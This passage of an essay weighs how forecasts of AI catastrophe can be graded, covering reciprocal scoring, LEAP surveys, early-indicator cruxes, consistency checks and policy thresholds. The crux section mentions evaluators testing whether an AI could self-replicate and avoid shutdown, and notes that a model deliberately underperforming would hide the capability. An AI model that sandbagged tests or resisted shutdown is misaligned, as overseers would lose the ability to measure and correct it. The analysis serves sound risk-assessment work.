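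AI forecasts are harder to analyze this way because they are judgments, and the skeptics' 0.12% presumably already includes some allowance for being wrong, though it must be small. A skeptic who thought there was a 10% chance that the concerned group's 20% was right would have to forecast at least 2%, so a skeptic who forecasts 0.12% can give that group at most a 0.6% chance of being right. Doubt changes the concerned group's forecast much less, proportionally. A concerned expert who gives the skeptics a 10% chance of being right moves only from 20% to 18%.

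The concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. The 30-step collider argument supports the skeptics' doubt. An argument with ten steps, each 90% likely to hold, has only a 35% chance of holding as a whole. But that would lower the concerned group's 20% to about 7% if there were no other route to catastrophe, still far above the skeptics' 0.12%.

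### Other forecasters as the grader

If nobody can wait for the outcome, forecasts can be scored against another group's forecasts instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on. Karger and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters rewarded through reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded through a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

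The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, grading each forecast against the other group's typical forecast. As with market prices and surrogate scores, whoever matches the benchmark gets the best score, even if the benchmark is wrong. The experiment with checkable questions can't rule out such an error for extinction, because a group can be good at forecasting everyday politics and still share a large error about something that has never happened.

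The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. People who predict others' forecasts well may also judge risk well, which would support the lower estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do, and a participant with an unusually high estimate who assumed this would predict others' forecasts badly, whether or not the high estimate was right.

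Using a panel as the grader can also change what a forecast means. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world best matched a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected. Panelists were forecasting a share of the panel rather than the probability of rapid progress, so one who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure.

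### Early indicators and smaller disasters

Another approach is to ask questions that will resolve soon and whose answers should change people's minds about the catastrophe. The adversarial collaboration searched for such questions, which it called cruxes, that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

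The effect is small even for a strong crux. In one illustration, a skeptic starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe and gives the indicator a 20% chance of occurring. The skeptic would move to 3.4% if it occurred and 0.4% if it didn't. Weighted by their likelihood, these must average to the original 1%, since a forecaster who expected to be more worried in 2030 should already be more worried now.

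Suppose the testing organization, which is the grader here, wrongly reports the capability in 10% of cases where it is absent and misses it in 10% of cases where it is present. A positive report would then raise the skeptic's forecast only to about 2.5%. A model that deliberately performed badly on the test would cause the organization to miss the capability. The larger problem is that the 3.4% is itself an untested forecast, because an accurate test result shows that the capability exists but not how often it leads to catastrophe.

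The skeptics would update most on lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group would update most on progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds, which again makes other forecasters the grader.

Smaller disasters are more common than catastrophes and can test some of the same beliefs. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk model predicts the right number of lesser accidents. In a 2026 LEAP survey, participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were therefore not generally less worried than experts about AI harm, at least on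 this scale.

The grader for an AI catastrophe is whoever decides whether AI caused it. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, where the cause may be hard to establish. If an AI system mismanages a power grid during a storm that would have damaged the grid anyway, investigators could reasonably disagree about whether AI caused the damage. They might also blame AI for cyberattacks that people planned and would have carried out without it.

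Even with perfect labels, judging forecasts of AI catastrophe would require extrapolating from far smaller disasters. An event that kills 10% of humanity kills about 800 million people, 16 million times as many as one that kills 50. If the chance that a disaster exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, about one in 4,000 disasters that kill at least 50 people would kill 800 million or more. If the chance is inversely proportional to the size itself, the figure is one in 16 million. If the square-root pattern held, an estimate from 20 accurately recorded disasters would have a 95% range of about one in 100 to one in 150,000. Small disasters may also be a poor guide because an AI that deliberately took control might have little in common with one that caused a blackout.

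### Consistency checks

Forecasts can also be checked against each other. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. AI experts gave medians of 15% and 5%. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, at least some of them must have contradicted themselves.

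A consistency check grades forecasts against the rules of probability, which are fixed and impartial. It can still raise a false alarm if two questions only look equivalent, as may have happened with Bostrom's statement and AGI. Its misses are far more serious, because perfectly consistent forecasts can be badly wrong, and forecasters who give probabilities as different as 0.12% and 20% can both pass every check.

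Comparing a group's forecasts with each other can show what else the group must believe. The skeptics gave 0.12% to existential catastrophe by 2100 but 30% to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. If the risk up to 2100 continued at the same rate, it would total only about 1.6% over 1,000 years. The skeptics must therefore expect much greater danger later, or expect most of the harm to fall short of existential catastrophe. Their forecasts are coherent, since their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. A 21st century without an AI catastrophe would therefore do little to show whether they were right about the longer term.

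### Whether untestable probabilities should guide policy

Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, argued with colleagues in 2022 that forecasting tournaments are the wrong way to assess rare disasters. As Tetlock, Lu and Mellers describe the concern in *False Dichotomy Alert*, better forecasts of ordinary events are of little use if forecasters miss the one extreme outcome that does most of the damage. On this view, society should take precautions against risks that could spread through the whole system, even if many turn out to be false alarms.

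Tetlock and colleagues concede that the tournaments that established superforecasters' skill asked about events with chances of roughly 10% to 90%, and that nobody had tested whether the skill extends to very rare events. They also concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of training and selection to shrink toward zero as events become rarer. But they argue that precaution still requires probability judgments. If no danger is too improbable to act on, anyone who can imagine a worst case can veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the LHC. Deciding which worst cases to ignore is a judgment about probability, and stating it openly lets other people challenge it.

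That is a good argument for stating probabilities, but it doesn't make the available ones reliable. Some decisions depend on whose numbers one uses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also brings forward engineered pandemics. The tournament experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' figures make speeding up science harmful on balance if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the superforecasters' figures to give the same result. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but no resolved question shows which group is better at estimating extinction risk.

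Forecasts can be less accurate when they only need to show whether a risk exceeds a fixed threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which covers a panel that rated AI risks anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, says that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress, so the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten to reach that threshold. But a threshold based only on probability ignores the size of the loss, and a 1% chance of 800 million deaths is still an expected loss of 8 million lives.

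Some decisions may not depend on whether the risk is 0.12%, as the skeptics estimate, or 20%, as the concerned group does. Suppose a safety measure would remove one hundredth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. It would save an expected 96,000 lives on the skeptics' estimate and 16 million on the concerned group's. If the same money could save 1,000 lives elsewhere, the measure would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 80,000, which is about a hundredth of the skeptics' estimate. But a decades-long halt to AI development, which would give up large medical and economic benefits, might be justified at 20% and not at 0.12%.

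This way of deciding requires an estimate of the probability, though only a rough one. At 1 in 15 million, the public's answer when asked for odds, the measure would save about five lives and be a poor use of the money. An analyst who recommends the measure should therefore give the break-even probability of 1 in 80,000 and explain why the risk is likely to be higher. The skeptics' estimate is useful evidence that it is higher, because the skeptics had heard the case for a high risk and rejected it.
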